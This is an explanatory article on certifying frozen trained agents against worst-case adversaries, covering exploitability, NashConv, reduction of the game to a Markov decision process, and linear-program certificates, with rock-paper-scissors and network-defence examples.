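# Certifying a Fixed Trained Agent Against Adversaries: Best Responses and Exploitability

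## What does it mean to certify a fixed agent against an adversary?

Certifying a fixed agent means proving a limit on how badly any adversary could make it perform. The agent is a program that learned its behaviour through training, such as a poker player or a controller that defends a computer network. Its training has ended, so it always responds to the same situation with the same choice, or with the same probability for each choice. The adversary controls the remaining choices and tries to lower the agent's score. It may be a human opponent, another program or a hostile environment. It may study the agent for as long as it likes before play begins, and the agent will not adapt.

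Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from game theory, and in particular from a model called the stochastic game.

### Stochastic games and policies

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. At every moment the game is in some state, which contains everything that affects what can happen next. The players choose actions, each receives a payoff, and the game moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the actions.

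*Markov (aka stochastic) games* (Farina, 2024) defines a Markov game by a finite set of states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, payoffs $r_i(s,a)$ and a distribution over starting states. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later payoffs count for less, so player $i$'s total payoff over an endless game is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_i(s_t, a_t)$. Games with a fixed number of steps need no discounting, because a finite sum cannot diverge.

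In the general case, both players act at once. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* includes two narrower cases in its classification: turn-based games, where each state belongs to the one player who chooses there, and Markov decision processes (MDPs), where a single player makes all the choices.

The agent and the adversary each follow a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In Farina's broadest definition, a policy may depend on the whole history of play, while a stationary policy depends only on the current state.

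A game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever the agent gains, the adversary loses. Assuming a zero-sum game is cautious. Real attackers may have aims other than lowering the agent's payoff, but no policy they play can lower it further than a purely hostile adversary could.

### The worst case and the distance from perfect play

Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy, $\sigma$ for the adversary's, and $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the agent's expected payoff when the two meet. A best response is an adversary policy that does as well as any policy can against the fixed agent:

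$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi) \in \arg\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

The agent's worst-case value is its expected payoff against a best response:

$$W(\pi) = \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

The game value is the payoff that a perfect agent could guarantee itself:

$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma) = \min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

The second equality is the minimax theorem, which Shapley extended to zero-sum stochastic games. It means that neither side loses anything by having to commit to its policy first, provided that it commits to the right one. Exploitability is the gap between the game value and the worst-case value:

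$$E(\pi) = v^* - W(\pi)$$

*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) defines the exploitability of a single strategy this way. Exploitability is never negative, because $v^*$ is the best worst-case value any policy achieves. An exploitability of zero means that no agent has a better worst-case guarantee.

Rock-paper-scissors is a stochastic game with only one state, and the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose that a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing, and that a frozen agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The adversary has three constant answers:

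| Adversary always plays | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Adversary's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

An adversary that mixes the three moves earns a weighted average of the last column, which cannot exceed 0.25. Changing tactics from round to round does not help, because the agent's odds don't depend on earlier rounds. Always playing paper is therefore a best response, and the agent's worst-case value is −0.25 a round. The game value is 0, because either player can guarantee an average payoff of 0 by playing each move a third of the time. The agent's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

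The table is already a small certificate, because anyone can redo the sums and they cover every possible adversary. By the same sums, an agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the largest possible. Any other predictable choice is just as exploitable, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*.

### Two different claims

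Someone certifying an agent may want to claim that it fails with probability at most $x$ against any adversary. If the agent's payoff is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, this claim is equivalent to $W(\pi) \ge 1 - x$. It depends only on the agent's worst-case value, not on how well a perfect agent would have done.

A different claim is that the agent is within $x$ of perfect play, meaning $v^* - W(\pi) \le x$. Establishing this also requires the game value $v^*$, or at least a proven upper bound on it.

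An agent's exploitability and its worst-case loss differ in games that favour one side. Rudolph and colleagues list the values of five games, including a 3×3 version of Dark Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite edges of a board without seeing each other's moves. Its value to the first player is 1.00, so a perfect first player always wins. An agent playing second can therefore have zero exploitability and still lose every game to a best response. Their version of Liar's Dice has a value of about 0.018, so exploitability and worst-case loss are nearly equal.

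For safety, the first claim is usually the one that matters. An operator needs to know how often a system can fail, even if a perfect system would fail as often. The second claim is useful for comparing training methods, because it separates the agent's faults from the difficulty of the game.

The first claim also usually takes less computation to check. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) observes that computing the game value is generally as hard as finding an optimal policy. Computing a frozen agent's worst-case value takes only polynomial time when the adversary sees the whole state and the states can be listed.

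### NashConv and policies for both seats

Developers often have trained policies for both sides of a game, and then they can measure the distance from perfect play without computing the game value. Call the policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let $u_1$ and $u_2 = -u_1$ be the two players' expected payoffs. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, a paper on a software library for research on games, ask how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

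$$\delta_1 = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2) - u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

$$\delta_2 = \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2') - u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

NashConv is the sum of these gains. The two subtracted terms cancel, because the payoffs add up to zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2')$$

Two best-response calculations are enough to compute this. The result is zero exactly when neither player can gain by deviating, that is, at a Nash equilibrium.

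NashConv also equals the sum of the two policies' exploitabilities. If $v^*$ is the game value, the first policy's exploitability is $v^* - \min_{\pi_2'} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2')$ and the second's is $\max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2) - v^*$, so $v^*$ cancels when they are added. Timbers and colleagues derive NashConv this way, though the last step of their printed equation is missing a minus sign.

If the rock-heavy agent from the example plays in the first seat against a player in the second that always chooses scissors, the agent earns 0.25 a round. It could earn 1 by always playing rock, a gain of 0.75. The scissors player could switch to paper and go from −0.25 to 0.25, a gain of 0.5. These gains add up to a NashConv of 1.25. The exploitabilities are 0.25 for the agent and 1 for the scissors player, which also add up to 1.25, although the individual terms differ.

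Since neither exploitability can be negative, NashConv is an upper bound on each of them. This makes it useful for certification, but the bound gets looser as the policy in the other seat becomes more exploitable. Here the bound is 1.25, while the agent's exploitability is only 0.25. If the player in the second seat instead picks each move a third of the time, NashConv drops to 0.25 and the bound is exact.

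Published exploitability figures need care because papers define the term differently. Lanctot and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues, Rudolph and colleagues, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability. For two players, this halved figure is what a worst-case opponent earns above the fair share when it plays each seat half of the time. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the name exploitability for the undivided sum, which Holeček and Lisý (2026) call NashConv in *NashDreamer*. Ganzfried takes the larger of the two players' figures. For the pair above, the halved figure is 0.625, the undivided sum is 1.25, and the larger figure is 1. The reproduction study *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*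 (2021) had to settle on one measure because the original papers sometimes reported exploitability and sometimes NashConv, and in poker sometimes used thousandths of a blind per hand.

### Why match results settle neither claim

A match record estimates $u(\pi,\sigma)$ only for the few opponents $\sigma$ that the agent happened to face, whereas the worst-case value is the minimum of $u(\pi,\sigma)$ over all possible opponents. The rock-heavy agent breaks even against a player that mixes evenly and wins 0.25 a round against one that always plays scissors. Against a pool of such opponents, it would have a good record that didn't reveal its weakness to paper.

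*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives two reasons to distrust such records: they depend strongly on which agents are in the pool, and the results can run in circles. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports such a circle among agents trained for competitive Pokémon battles. In sets of 100 games, one agent beat a second 83 to 17, the second beat a third 83 to 17, and the third beat the first 62 to 38. The highest-rated agent won matches against a human who had qualified for the world championships, but an adversary that the researchers trained specifically against that agent eventually won about 100% of their games.

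Match records can also understate a known weakness. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, Timbers and colleagues matched a program trained with CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium play, against one trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The CFR+ program won by an average of 0.72 per game. The A2C program's NashConv was 4.78, or 2.39 per seat, slightly worse than that of a player choosing at random. The CFR+ program therefore won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. An equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum expected result, but it isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing evenly among the three moves only ties, on average, with a player that always chooses rock.

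*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports that card-game agents closely matched in direct play came out 28 points apart against an adversary trained to beat them. The paper uses "certification" for a protocol that fixes the number of games in advance to confirm a narrow edge over one rival program. This protocol is statistically sound for that opponent, but it does not bound the agent's performance against others.

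Match results still have some value. Rudolph and colleagues found similar patterns in head-to-head play and in exploitability across their five games, and they note that agents with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice. But certifying an agent from its match results would require the reverse inference, from winning reliably to low exploitability. Matches also reveal differences that a worst-case measure misses. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is clearly better.

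### Bounds from below and from above

Suppose that somebody has found an adversary $\sigma$ that does well against the agent. By definition the worst case is at least as bad as this one, so

$$W(\pi) \le u(\pi,\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad E(\pi) \ge v^* - u(\pi,\sigma)$$

The find proves a weakness, and it bounds the possible damage from below: an adversary can do at least this much harm. A better adversary may exist. A certificate has to supply the opposite inequality, a number $c$ such that

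$$u(\pi,\sigma) \ge c \quad\text{for every adversary } \sigma \text{ in a stated class}$$

Certifying a fixed agent sets an upper bound on the damage that any adversary in a given class can do to it. The class is part of the claim, because an adversary that can see hidden cards may do more harm than one that cannot.

A tester who played only rock and scissors against the rock-heavy agent would correctly find that it does not lose on average to either. The tester would be wrong to conclude that the agent is safe, because it loses an average of 0.25 a round to paper. More trials with rock and scissors would measure those two averages more precisely but would not reveal the loss to paper.

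The same limit applies when a game is too large for an exact calculation and researchers train an adversary by reinforcement learning instead. Angliss and colleagues describe the highest win rate of such an adversary as a lower bound on the agent's true exploitability, and they advise running further trials if it stays below 100%. Further trials can raise the lower bound but cannot establish an upper bound. If an adversary wins every game, the distinction no longer matters because no adversary could do better. A lower bound estimated from played games is also subject to sampling error. In the Legends of Code and Magic experiments, the win rate was uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way after 1,000 games.

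An exact best response gives equal lower and upper bounds on how much an adversary can win. In the rock-paper-scissors table, the row for paper shows that an adversary can win 0.25 a round, and the three rows together prove that none can win more.

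## Why does freezing the agent make the worst case computable?

A frozen agent chooses its actions with fixed probabilities. A tester who knows those probabilities can treat the agent as part of the environment's randomness, which leaves the adversary as the only decision-maker. The problem is then a Markov decision process (MDP), and efficient algorithms for solving MDPs have existed for decades. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) counts chance as half a player, so in its terminology, freezing the agent turns a 2½-player game into a 1½-player game.

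### Averaging over the agent's choices

In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The adversary picks an action $b$ without seeing the draw, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. Anyone who knows the agent's odds can average over them to get the chance of each next state for each adversary action:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

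Payoffs average in the same way:

$$r_\pi(s,b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a,b)$$

Neither formula contains an unknown. A tester queries the agent's policy once in every state, writes down the odds and computes the weighted sums.

Suppose an agent defends a small computer network. In the starting state, $s_0$, it watches the gateway 80% of the time and installs updates the other 20%. The adversary can either rush the gateway or probe for a foothold on one of the machines. A rush works only if the agent is not watching, so its chance of success is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A probe works 37.5% of the time if the agent is watching and always if it isn't, so its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. These odds already include the agent's fixed probabilities, so the adversary can treat its options as two gambles with known odds and doesn't have to model the agent separately.

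Turn-based games fit the same formula if the player who is not choosing has a single dummy action. If the adversary sees the agent's action before responding, the state in which the adversary responds must include that action.

The averaging is exact because the agent's action probabilities depend only on the current state (which must include the agent's memory, if it has any). Each sequence of states is therefore as likely in the MDP as in the original game, whatever the adversary does. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, separates exact reductions, which preserve values and solutions, from analogies that fail under identifiable conditions. Freezing the agent gives an exact reduction. If the agent kept learning, $P_\pi$ would shift during play and the calculation would describe an earlier version of the agent. Garrido-Merchán gives this non-stationarity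 as the reason a learner cannot treat other learners as a fixed environment.

### The adversary needs neither memory nor dice

Let $V(s')$ be the highest failure probability that the adversary can achieve from state $s'$. If the adversary takes action $b$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards, the agent fails with probability $\sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s,b)\,V(s')$. Choosing at random among several actions gives a weighted average of their failure probabilities, which cannot exceed that of the best single action.

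Memory doesn't help either, because the sum depends on $s$ and $b$, not on how the game reached $s$. An action that is best on the first visit is still best on the tenth. So the adversary can choose one action for each state in advance and do as well as any policy can. Randomising helps against an opponent who might otherwise anticipate the next move, but a frozen agent's odds are fixed, so it can't adapt to a predictable adversary.

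If the game has a time limit, the best action may depend on how many steps remain, so the state should include the step count. When several actions tie for best, the adversary has to pick one that makes progress. For example, if it can wait in place, waiting can have the same value as attacking because it preserves the chance of a later success, but an adversary that waits forever never succeeds. A finite MDP always has a best response that breaks ties this way.

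The adversary thus has only finitely many policies worth considering, though far too many to try one by one. With two actions in each of 50 states, there are $2^{50}$ of them, more than a thousand trillion.

### A linear program for the largest failure probability

Linear programming avoids the enumeration. A linear program is a problem of choosing numbers to make a weighted sum as small or as large as possible, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Let $F$ be the set of failure states, where play stops. The program has one variable $V(s)$ for each state:

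$$\text{minimise } \sum_s V(s)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad V(s) = 1 \ \text{ for } s \in F, \qquad V(s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } s,$$

$$V(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s,b)\, V(s') \quad \text{for every } s \notin F \text{ and every } b$$

The solution gives the largest failure probability any adversary can achieve from each state. The first of the argument's two halves makes certificates possible.

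Take any numbers $V$ that satisfy the constraints, whether or not they minimise the sum. Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ steps. Whatever action the adversary takes next, the last constraint implies that the expected value of $V$ in the next state is no higher than $V(s_t)$. Taking an action at random, or because of something that happened earlier, makes no difference, since the inequality holds for all of the actions. By induction, the expected value of $V(s_t)$ never exceeds $V(s_0)$. But $V$ equals 1 in failure states and is never negative elsewhere, so its expected value is at least the probability that the agent has already failed. Therefore

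$$\Pr(\text{failure within } t \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[V(s_t)] \;\le\; V(s_0)$$

for every $t$, and the same bound holds for the probability of ever failing. The proof assumes nothing about the adversary's memory, randomness or computing power.

For the other half, let $V^*(s)$ be the true largest failure probability from each state. These numbers satisfy the constraints because the adversary can always take action $b$ and then play as well as possible. By the first half, any numbers that satisfy the constraints are at least $V^*$ in every state. Minimising the sum therefore gives exactly $V^*$.

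The program must include the condition $V(s) \ge 0$. Without it, a safe state that leads only back to itself would have only the constraint $V(s) \ge V(s)$, which always holds, so the minimisation could lower its value without limit.

The linear program has one inequality for each pair of a state and an adversary action. *Finding Optimal Strategies of Almost Acyclic Simple Stochatic Games* (Auger, Coucheney and Strozecki, 2014) uses a linear program with one variable per position to compute best responses in a related class of games. It gives a bound of at most about the fourth power of the number of positions on the number of arithmetic operations. This bound is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state.

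Until November 2026, the general bound on the number of operations needed to solve a linear program also depended on how many digits the input numbers had. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method, the first polynomial-time algorithm for the problem, performs more operations when the numbers are longer. OpenAI's new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of operations depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. Neural networks output probabilities with many digits, but the bound no longer depends on that length.

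### Rush or probe

The network example needs only one more state. In $s_1$, the adversary has a foothold on one machine. It can strike from there, and because the agent isolates the machine half of the time, the strike makes the agent fail with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the game safely. The adversary can also return to $s_0$. Back in $s_0$, a rush or a probe that doesn't succeed ends the game safely as well. The failure state has the value 1 and the safe state has the value 0, which leaves two unknowns and four inequalities:

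| State and action | Outcome | Inequality | With $V(s_0)=0.25$, $V(s_1)=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$: rush | Failure 0.2, safe 0.8 | $V(s_0) \ge 0.2$ | 0.25 ≥ 0.2 |
| $s_0$: probe | $s_1$ 0.5, safe 0.5 | $V(s_0) \ge 0.5\,V(s_1)$ | 0.25 ≥ 0.25 |
| $s_1$: strike | Failure 0.5, safe 0.5 | $V(s_1) \ge 0.5$ | 0.5 ≥ 0.5 |
| $s_1$: return | $s_0$ | $V(s_1) \ge V(s_0)$ | 0.5 ≥ 0.25 |

The strike inequality makes $V(s_1)$ at least 0.5, and the probe inequality then makes $V(s_0)$ at least 0.25. Since 0.5 and 0.25 also satisfy the other two inequalities, they are the solution. The agent therefore fails at most 25% of the time against any adversary, and an adversary that probes and then strikes reaches this bound, because it makes the agent fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the agent scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, its worst-case value is 0.75.

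An adversary that looks only one step ahead does worse. A probe never causes a failure on the next step, so this adversary rushes and succeeds 20% of the time. A tester who took 20% as the worst case would be wrong, and the error can be found by checking the table. If $V(s_0)$ were 0.2 and $V(s_1)$ were 0.5, the probe inequality would require 0.2 ≥ 0.25, which is false. Someone could reject the claim this way without having thought of the stronger attack.

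Looser bounds pass the same test. The values $V(s_0)=0.3$ and $V(s_1)=0.6$ satisfy all four inequalities, so they prove that the agent fails at most 30% of the time, although the true worst case is lower. The proof holds wherever the numbers came from, even if the program that produced them didn't finish running.

The gaps in the table measure how much the adversary loses by choosing a worse action. It loses 0.05 by rushing instead of probing, and 0.25 by returning from $s_1$. Improving the agent's behaviour in $s_1$ alone will never bring the worst case below 0.2, because the adversary could still rush.

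Value iteration is a common alternative to linear programming that looks one step further ahead in each round. It starts with the value 1 in failure states and 0 everywhere else. Each round then replaces every state's value with the highest expected value of the next state that the adversary can achieve, using the values from the previous round. After $k$ rounds, $V_k(s)$ is the adversary's largest chance of causing a failure within $k$ steps of state $s$. In the example, $V_1(s_0)$ is 0.2 and $V_2(s_0)$ is 0.25, after which the values stop changing.

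In games with loops, value iteration can keep raising the values forever, and it is easy to stop too soon. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.001 and the adversary can repeat it without limit. The agent will eventually fail with probability 1. Value iteration gives 0.001 after one round and 0.001999 after two, so a program that stops once the change drops below 0.001 would report a failure probability of about 0.002. The inequality for this state is $V \ge 0.001 + 0.999\,V$, which only values of at least 1 satisfy. An intermediate result of value iteration is a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability, as is the success rate of any known attack, and it becomes a certificate only if it satisfies the inequalities.

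### Discounted payoffs

Many agents collect payoffs over time instead of simply succeeding or failing. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the agent's worst-case value $W(s)$ from each state is the solution of another linear program:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_s W(s)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad W(s) \le r_\pi(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s,b)\, W(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } b$$

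The inequality points the other way because $W$ measures what the agent earns, which the adversary wants to make small. Any numbers that satisfy the constraints are amounts the agent is sure to earn on average, whoever it plays.

This program needs no side conditions like $V \ge 0$. Each round of value iteration multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of guesses by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so only one set of values can stay unchanged. An operation that shrinks differences this way is called a contraction. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) states a standard lemma that gives an error bound for contractions. Here, it implies that if one round changes no value by more than $\delta$, every value is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the error is at most 0.1, so subtracting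 0.1 from each computed value gives a proven lower bound on the true value. For a given $\delta$, the error bound gets looser as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Exact solutions can also be computed. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) gives faster strongly polynomial methods that reduce the exact problem to evaluating given policies and finding approximately optimal values.

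But discounting can change which attack counts as the worst. Suppose that a failure gives the network agent a loss of 1 and that nothing else affects its payoff. Rushing causes an average loss of 0.2. Probing and then striking causes an average loss of 0.25, but one step later, so the discounted loss is 0.25$\gamma$. For $\gamma$ below 0.8, rushing is the adversary's best response and the calculation gives a worst loss of 0.2, even though an adversary that probes first makes the agent fail 25% of the time. An operator who cares whether a failure ever happens should use the undiscounted program.

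Games with a fixed number of steps are simpler still. The tester works backwards from the last step, computing the adversary's best action at each step. In $s_0$, the adversary should rush if one step is left and probe if two or more are left.

### When the adversary can block a goal forever

Some agents succeed only by reaching a goal, such as delivering a message, and the adversary tries to keep that from happening. The natural program for the agent's guaranteed probability of success $g(s)$ is to maximise $\sum_s g(s)$ subject to $g = 1$ in goal states, $g \le 1$ everywhere, and

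$$g(s) \le \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s,b)\, g(s') \quad \text{for every other state } s \text{ and every } b$$

This program can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a message is waiting at a relay, and at each step the adversary either blocks it, leaving it there, or lets it through. Letting it through gives the constraint $g \le 1$, and blocking it gives $g \le g$, which is always true. The program therefore returns $g = 1$, a guarantee of delivery, but the true value is 0 because the adversary can block the message forever.

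The remedy is to first find the states where the adversary can avoid the goal forever and set their values to 0. The procedure starts with a list of all states except the goals. It crosses out any state where every adversary action has some chance of leading to a goal or a state already crossed out, and repeats until a pass crosses out nothing. In each state still on the list, the adversary has an action that is certain to keep the game in listed states, so it can avoid the goal forever. The relay stays on the list because of the block action.

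The procedure takes little computation because it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Auger and colleagues use a similar procedure when both players' policies are fixed, and it finishes in at most as many rounds as there are positions.

After this step the linear program is correct. From any state outside the list, the adversary cannot stall indefinitely, so the game eventually reaches either a goal, where $g$ is 1, or a listed state, where $g$ is 0. The constraints prevent the expected value of $g$ from dropping, whatever the adversary does, so $g(s_0)$ is at most the agent's probability of success.

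The program for failure probabilities needs no such preparation, because stalling helps the agent there. A loop that never leads to failure should have the value 0, and minimisation gives it that value. Designers can often avoid the issue by adding a deadline and counting a missed deadline as a failure, so that the program for failure probabilities applies.

### Solving the whole game

Finding a perfect agent is a different problem from testing a frozen one. Researchers have most often studied the complexity of finding one in simple stochastic games, which Anne Condon introduced. Auger and colleagues describe these games as moving a pebble along the arrows of a graph. At some positions the agent chooses the next move, at some the adversary does, and at others a fair coin flip determines it. The agent wins if the pebble reaches a target, and the adversary wins otherwise, including when the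 game never ends.

The value of a position is the agent's chance of winning if both sides play perfectly. It is the maximum of the values one move away at the agent's positions, the minimum at the adversary's, and the average at coin-flip positions. Freezing the agent removes the maxima, and a linear program can compute the minima by making every value as large as the inequalities allow. Maxima require making values as small as the inequalities allow. When both occur, each set of values depends on the other, so this simple method no longer works.

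Condon showed in 1992 that the problem is nevertheless in both NP and coNP. The question is whether the agent can guarantee a winning probability of at least some threshold, such as 0.6. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. If the answer is yes, an optimal agent policy serves as the proof. It is short because simple stochastic games always have optimal policies that name one move for each position. To check it, one freezes the agent at that policy and solves the resulting MDP. If the answer is no, the proof is an adversary policy, and one freezes the adversary and computes how well the best agent does against it. Finding either policy may be hard, but checking it takes only polynomial time because freezing one player leaves an MDP.

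The winning probabilities are also short enough to write down. Auger and colleagues prove that, once both policies are fixed, every winning probability is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are at most $6^{n/2}$, where $n$ is the number of coin-flip positions. With 100 such positions, the bound has 39 digits.

Older algorithms for the whole game solve the frozen-agent problem repeatedly. The Hoffman–Karp algorithm starts with any agent policy and computes a best response to it, which Auger and colleagues do with a linear program. It then changes the agent's move wherever another option has a higher value against that response, and repeats. Each round strictly improves the agent, so the algorithm ends with an optimal policy, but in the worst case it takes exponentially many rounds. Certifying a frozen agent takes only one best-response calculation.

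For decades, until the autumn of 2026, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games, and Auger and colleagues listed the problem as open. In July 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (Zwick, 2026) improved a subexponential bound, one that grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. In October, Soleymani and Farina solved simple stochastic games in quasipolynomial time, roughly $\exp(O(\log^3 d))$ for $d$ states. Their algorithm keeps a box that is certain to contain the vector of values and repeatedly shrinks every side by an eighth. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, includes other quasipolynomial algorithms for related games from about the same time. By late November, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and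 Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal policies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information.

In turn-based games where both players see everything, a tester can therefore also compute the game value, and with it the agent's exact exploitability, in polynomial time. Certifying a frozen agent is still the simpler calculation, and it keeps a clear advantage when the players act simultaneously. For Shapley's discounted games with simultaneous moves, Soleymani and Farina obtain approximate values in quasipolynomial time.

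The exact value of such a game may not even be a fraction. Suppose that the agent and the adversary each choose left or right at the same moment. If both choose left, the agent earns 1 and the game ends. If both choose right, it earns 1 and they play again, with all later payoffs counting half as much. If the choices differ, the game ends and the agent earns nothing. A perfect agent chooses left with a probability $x$ that makes the adversary's two answers equally damaging. If $v$ is the game value, then

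$$v = x = (1-x)\left(1 + \tfrac{v}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{\sqrt{17}-3}{2} \approx 0.5616$$

No agent whose probabilities are ordinary fractions can play this game perfectly. Suppose a frozen agent chooses left 56% of the time. An adversary that always answers left limits it to 0.56. Answering right first and left afterwards is worse for the adversary, because the agent then earns 0.44 × (1 + 0.56/2) = 0.5632. The agent's worst-case value is exactly 0.56, which two inequalities are enough to prove. Its exploitability is $v - 0.56$, or about 0.0016.

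### What more processors can do

Large MDPs take a long time to solve, and adding processors may not shorten it much. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that finding optimal policies is P-complete, whether the game has a fixed number of steps, discounted payoffs or a long-run average cost. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. P-complete problems are the hardest of these to split among processors, because a very fast parallel algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that every problem in P has such an algorithm. P-completeness describes the worst case, so particular games may still divide well among processors.

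Games without chance are an exception. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that the deterministic versions of all three problems have very fast parallel algorithms. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position is an example. Once it is frozen, checking whether an adversary can beat it means searching a graph for a path from the starting position to one where the program has lost. If such a path exists, the adversary can win every time by following it, and otherwise it can never win.

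Checking an answer is easy to split across processors, even when finding it is not. Each inequality involves only one state, one action and the states that action can lead to, so the inequalities can be checked in parallel.

### Certificates for a separate program to check

Solvers for MDPs are large programs, and an error in one could produce a false guarantee. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the solver output a certificate along with its answer. The certificates work for any finite MDP and cover expected total rewards and the probability of reaching a set of states, such as failure states. The name refers to the true values, which are a fixed point because another round of value iteration leaves them unchanged.

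For an upper bound on the failure probability, such a certificate needs only the inequalities in the rush-or-probe table. For a lower bound, it also needs evidence that the adversary makes progress, because in a state where the adversary can wait, any value is consistent with waiting. The relay program went wrong for the same reason. An explicit adversary policy is one form of evidence, since anyone can compute how often it succeeds by solving a system of linear equations.

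Chatterjee and colleagues proved that their certificates are sound using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, and built a formally verified certificate checker. They also extended Storm, an MDP solver, to produce the certificates. Users of the certificates have to trust the small checker but not the solver, and producing the certificates added little to the computing time. They then used these tools to formally certify, for the first time, the reference results in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection of test problems.

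Rounding a solver's output can make it fail an exact check. If the true value is 1/3, for example, 0.333 may violate an inequality that 0.334 satisfies, and a checker that uses exact fractions will then reject it. Rounding up usually fixes this but makes the bound slightly looser.

The checker also needs the right probabilities. In the network example, the figure of 0.2 for a rush depends on the agent watching the gateway 80% of the time. If the deployed agent watched it only 70% of the time, the rush inequality would become $V(s_0) \ge 0.3$, and the certificate for 0.25 would no longer apply. Someone who doubts the table can rebuild it by querying the frozen agent in every state and recomputing the averages from the rules of the game.

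## Which trained agents fit the reduction?

The reduction fits any agent whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, provided that the game has finitely many states and actions. Many trained neural networks qualify, including feedforward networks that take the current state as input, output a probability for each action and store nothing between steps. The network's size hardly matters, because the tester needs only its outputs.

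The agent doesn't have to see the whole state. If it reacts to a sensor reading, its action probabilities are still fixed in each state, and are the same in all states that produce the same reading. A large language model can qualify too. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats one as a rule that maps states to actions, which is accurate as long as its input describes only the current state, without the earlier conversation.

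### Querying a network state by state

The tester queries the network in the starting state and records its action probabilities. For each adversary action, the tester adds every state that could come next, then repeats both steps in each new state until no more appear. The finished model contains only states that can arise against this agent.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that automates this for reinforcement-learning policies. The tool queries the network, builds the model and passes it to the solver Storm. In standard use there is no adversary and the agent makes all the choices, so freezing it leaves only chance, and Storm computes a single failure probability. If several actions remain open in a state, the model is an MDP, and Storm computes the best and worst cases.

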